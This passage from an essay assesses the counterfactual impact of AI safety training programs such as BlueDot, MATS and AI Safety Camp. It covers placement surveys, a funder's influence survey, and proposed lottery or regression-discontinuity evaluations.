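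This result is more reliable than most placement figures because BlueDot looked for everyone it had admitted, including people who never answered the survey. But BlueDot had more sources in 2024 than in 2022, so it was probably more likely to notice someone's safety work the second time.

BlueDot claims credit for only part of the increase of 105 people. In their applications, 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot compared those plans with what they had done since, read any survey answers it had from them, and judged that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. That is at most 6% of the people it admitted. The course cost about £150,000, which is around £7,500 for each of the 20 or £1,400 for each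 of the 105.

Even the smaller number lacks a comparison group. In the two years between the measurements, ChatGPT appeared and AI safety became much better known, so some people with no plans in 2022 would have become interested anyway. Some participants also went on to other programs, which could claim credit for the same careers. BlueDot could have compared participants with the roughly 108 applicants it did not admit, but it did not report what became of them. If the share of those applicants working in AI safety had gone from 5% to 25%, about two thirds of the rise among participants would probably have happened without the course.

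### What participants would have done instead

Programs can also ask people about their alternatives before the program has had time to change them. At the start of its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist.

| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
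| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Up to 37% would have been doing alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor. One scholar expected to do similar work with less guidance. Another would have gone to Constellation's Astra Fellowship or, failing that, continued a PhD. A third would have been a software developer.

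MATS asked scholars only what they would have done for one winter if they hadn't joined the program, and about a quarter said they would have worked alone. The answers are weaker evidence about where scholars would have been years later. Someone who would have spent the winter writing ordinary software might still have moved into AI safety a year later, and someone who would have done unpaid research alone might have given up.

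One respondent to the 2024 survey thought they would plausibly have become a better engineer if they had stayed in their old machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder.

### What alumni credit

In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni who had got past a first interview how the program had helped them in those hiring rounds. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers recognised. Only 8% said MATS had not contributed. These answers are about particular job applications, and someone MATS helped to get one job might have got a similar one without it.

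MATS asked alumni who had published research a more direct question, and 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. But MATS combines these two very different answers. If most alumni chose "possibly", we learn little more than that they were unsure. MATS also reports that 10% of alumni published more than six months sooner because of the program, and 14% published one to six months sooner.

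In its written conclusions from the survey for the third quarter of 2025, MATS says that alumni mainly named connections and a stronger résumé as benefits, and named skills less often. But skills have the most mentions in its own table, just ahead of a stronger résumé. The conclusion makes more sense if the analyst was adding categories together, because a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference have 75 mentions combined, compared with 32 for skills. Since one person could presumably choose several benefits, these totals don't show that more people valued contacts than skills.

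If a program teaches a fellow to do research they could not do before, the field can get more done. If the fellow mainly gains a line on a résumé and an introduction, they may only have taken a job that an equally able person would otherwise have got. Even then, the program may save employers some of the work of finding and assessing candidates, which is useful when they have few senior people to do it.

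The clearest claims that a program made a difference concern new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. By his account in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), MATS gave him time to develop an agenda and people to start Apollo with. He had already studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work and had a grant for it before he joined, so he would probably have counted as a success in a retention survey with or without the program. Jesse Hoogland was less sure about Timaeus, whose research agenda would probably have appeared in some form without MATS, but more than a year later.

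### The funder's survey

Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving wrote that article in March 2026 to persuade more people to work on "capacity-building", which includes running fellowships, courses, events and student groups. Her main evidence is a 2023 survey by her team, which had run a similar one in 2020. The 329 respondents were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. They included staff of AI labs and of policy and technical organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers.

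The team asked respondents to list the four most important influences on their current career path. It didn't suggest any answers, so people could name anything, including a partner or their own curiosity. Sixty percent named at least one program or organisation that the team was funding.

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
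| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 | 2% |

The number for MATS may be low partly because MATS was new and had few alumni from 2020 to 2022, the period that Bergal says the answers mainly reflect. Still, the order of the list suggests that people often become interested through a student group, a website or a conference, and only later apply to a fellowship. Adam Kaufman, for example, told Bergal that a student group at Harvard was probably necessary for him to consider AI safety seriously. He then went through MATS with a mentor at Redwood Research and stayed to work at Redwood.

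The 60% figure is evidence that these programs mattered to people, and it is more convincing because the question was open-ended rather than a checklist. It doesn't show that 60% of respondents would otherwise be doing something else, because an influence can be important without being necessary. The survey also covered only people in or close to the field, so it left out those who attended the same events and then went into other careers.

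The funder was also assessing work it had funded. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot, Constellation and 80,000 Hours. She acknowledges that the team found some respondents through capacity-building organisations, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind. The team tries to correct for this when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

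### Conversion or acceleration

AI Safety Camp is unusual in having paid for an outside assessment, Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024). Sam Holton, who led it, looked up the publications of 101 participants from three online camps, so the result did not depend on who answered a survey. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had since published something other than their camp project. After Holton excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, eight remained (7.9% of all participants) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

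In a survey by Arb, four of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was pivotal for nobody outside the 24, those four would be 1.6% of the 249 people Arb counted. Holton estimated a conversion rate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence, and a middle cost range of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

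This is about the same as BlueDot's 6%, but both estimates assume that people with no visible history in the field would have stayed out of it. That assumption is weak because everyone in AI safety once had no history in it. Arb was also not fully independent of the camp, since two of its directors had attended it, and it names one of them, Gavin Leech, as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Holton worked independently of these directors but let them and the camp's organisers comment on a draft. He had expected to find hardly anyone whose career had really changed, and was surprised to find several clear cases.

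In reply to the assessment, Kidd argued that conversion is the wrong thing to count, at least for MATS. Most of its scholars already know about AI safety before they apply, and many could get well-paid jobs in industry. They need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of experienced researchers. He thought the realistic alternative to MATS was a junior researcher with a grant who moves to a research hub and hopes that a mentor answers their emails. On that view, MATS is valuable mainly because it makes people competent sooner. One of the camp's organisers accepted this for MATS but said it did not describe the camp well, since the camp takes people at all stages and often part time.

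The value of bringing people into the field sooner depends on how long their work will matter. Suppose a program recruits ten people who would not otherwise have joined the field and brings in 60 others a year early. Over 30-year careers, the ten recruits add 300 years of work and the earlier starts add 60. But if only the next three years count, as some people with short timelines believe, the ten recruits add 30 years and the earlier starts still add 60. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so his emphasis on speed is at least consistent with his forecast.

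Even if all applicants would eventually have reached AI safety jobs, a program could still have done a lot of good by getting its alumni there sooner. Retention rates might not show this benefit, because alumni and rejected applicants could have the same rate five years later. A better measure would be the time from application to a first job in AI safety, for both groups.

### Admitting some fellows by lottery

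In 2026, forum users discussing Thomas-Walters's audit argued about whether MATS should choose some of its fellows at random. MATS would draw lots among applicants good enough to admit, then follow both those it admitted and those it turned away. Since only chance would separate the two groups, any large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program. One commenter, who compared the programs with those in global health, thought this could show which outcomes MATS changes. For example, MATS might get people more jobs but not better ones, or keep them out of capabilities work.

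A program could hold a lottery near the admission threshold and still guarantee places to the strongest applicants. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list, according to *MATS fellow selection*. It could have admitted the top 60 outright and filled the other 60 places by lottery from the remaining 123 people.

One lottery of that size would give only an imprecise estimate of the program's effect. If 80% of the winners and 65% of the losers later worked in AI safety, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to 31 percentage points. Four similar rounds would narrow it to roughly 7 to 23 points. With three cohorts a year, MATS could run four rounds in little more than a year, but it would then have to wait for careers to develop. Kidd says the most important results, such as new organisations and leading jobs, typically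 take six to 18 months to appear. The commenter who proposed the trial thought career progress might need three to five years.

Kidd doubted that the answer would justify the lottery's drawbacks. Mentors volunteer their time, expect to choose whom they work with, and are harder to replace than fellows. If the lottery gave them weaker fellows, it would waste some of their time and might drive them away. He also thought that every cohort matters because very powerful AI may be only a few years away. Others worried about fairness, since an applicant could do everything right and still lose a career opportunity to chance. A supporter replied that MATS could explain the rules in advance and give those who lost a certificate showing that they had reached the final draw.

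Little would be lost if MATS can barely tell borderline applicants apart, and there is some evidence of that. *MATS fellow selection* concludes that information from applications explains at most about 25% of the variation in how mentors later rate fellows, although its figures for three cohorts range from 8% to 34%. This probably understates what MATS knows, because only admitted fellows have ratings and mentors also learn from interviews and work tests. Even so, the 115th applicant is probably not reliably better than the 125th.

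Kidd also gave arguments for a trial. MATS might be choosing fellows badly without realising it, and a panel of experts could perhaps judge the research at the end of the program, which would give a result long before the fellows' careers develop.

Some applicants who lost a lottery for MATS places would join another fellowship, and others would apply to MATS again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) suggests that people who came close to getting in are more likely to reapply. A lottery would therefore compare attending MATS now with whatever else applicants could find, including a later place at MATS. A donor to MATS needs that comparison, but it would understate what fellowships as a whole contribute.

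### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a cheaper method that needs no lottery, called a regression discontinuity design. Programs score their applicants and admit those above some cutoff. Someone just above it is probably very similar to someone just below, but only one of them gets in. Researchers plot a later outcome against the application score, fit a trend on each side and measure the jump where the trends meet the cutoff. If *Y* is the outcome, *s* the score and *c* the cutoff, the estimated effect is

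E[*Y* | *s* just above *c*] − E[*Y* | *s* just below *c*].

Thomas-Walters suggests measuring *Y* as full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Anyone can look up both on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so the study would not depend on a survey. It could use past cohorts, and mentors would not have to accept fellows they had not chosen. Programs would need new consent from past applicants or a documented legal justification for using their data, and would have to keep individuals' identities out of the analysis.

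Researchers have used this method to study grants and start-up accelerators. The People Lab's study of public service fellowships similarly compared fellows with unsuccessful finalists. ARENA has apparently tried something like it too. Someone from the program wrote that it had looked at applicants near the admission cutoff and found that attending made a difference, but that this might be because employers treat ARENA as a mark of quality. ARENA has not published the comparison.

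Finding the right cutoff at MATS would be tricky. Mentors decide whom to admit by ranking the applicants to their own streams, so a study would have to compare the lowest-ranked people admitted to each stream with the highest-ranked people rejected. It would then have to combine dozens of very small groups whose mentors were looking for different things. The earlier score cutoff, which decided which 600 or so applicants reached the final stage in summer 2026, wouldn't work. Mentors almost never ranked the people who had only just passed it, so hardly anyone on either side attended MATS, and there would be no effect to find. Most other programs are even smaller, which is why Thomas-Walters would prefer a joint study.

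Critics also pointed out that the method measures only what happens to borderline applicants. Someone in the discussion who had worked with ML4Good said that its cohorts of about 15 exist mainly for the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A comparison at the cutoff would miss those top participants. On the other hand, outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may change more careers among borderline applicants than among the best ones. The result would be more useful for deciding whether to expand a cohort from 100 to 120 than for deciding whether to run the program at all.

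A program could also analyse data on its past cohorts and publish the study only if the results were favourable. Announcing the outcomes to be measured and the method beforehand would help, as would having someone classify people's jobs without knowing who had been admitted.

Neither design can show whether someone else would have done a fellow's job equally well. Admitted and rejected applicants often compete for the same jobs, which makes the problem worse. If a fellow beats a rejected applicant to a job at METR, the gap between the two groups widens even though the number of people in the field stays the same. To find out, someone would have to ask hiring managers who else was in the final round and what they would have done if the fellow had not applied. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that had come close to answering this question, 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in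 which its headhunting led an employer to hire someone it had not otherwise been considering.
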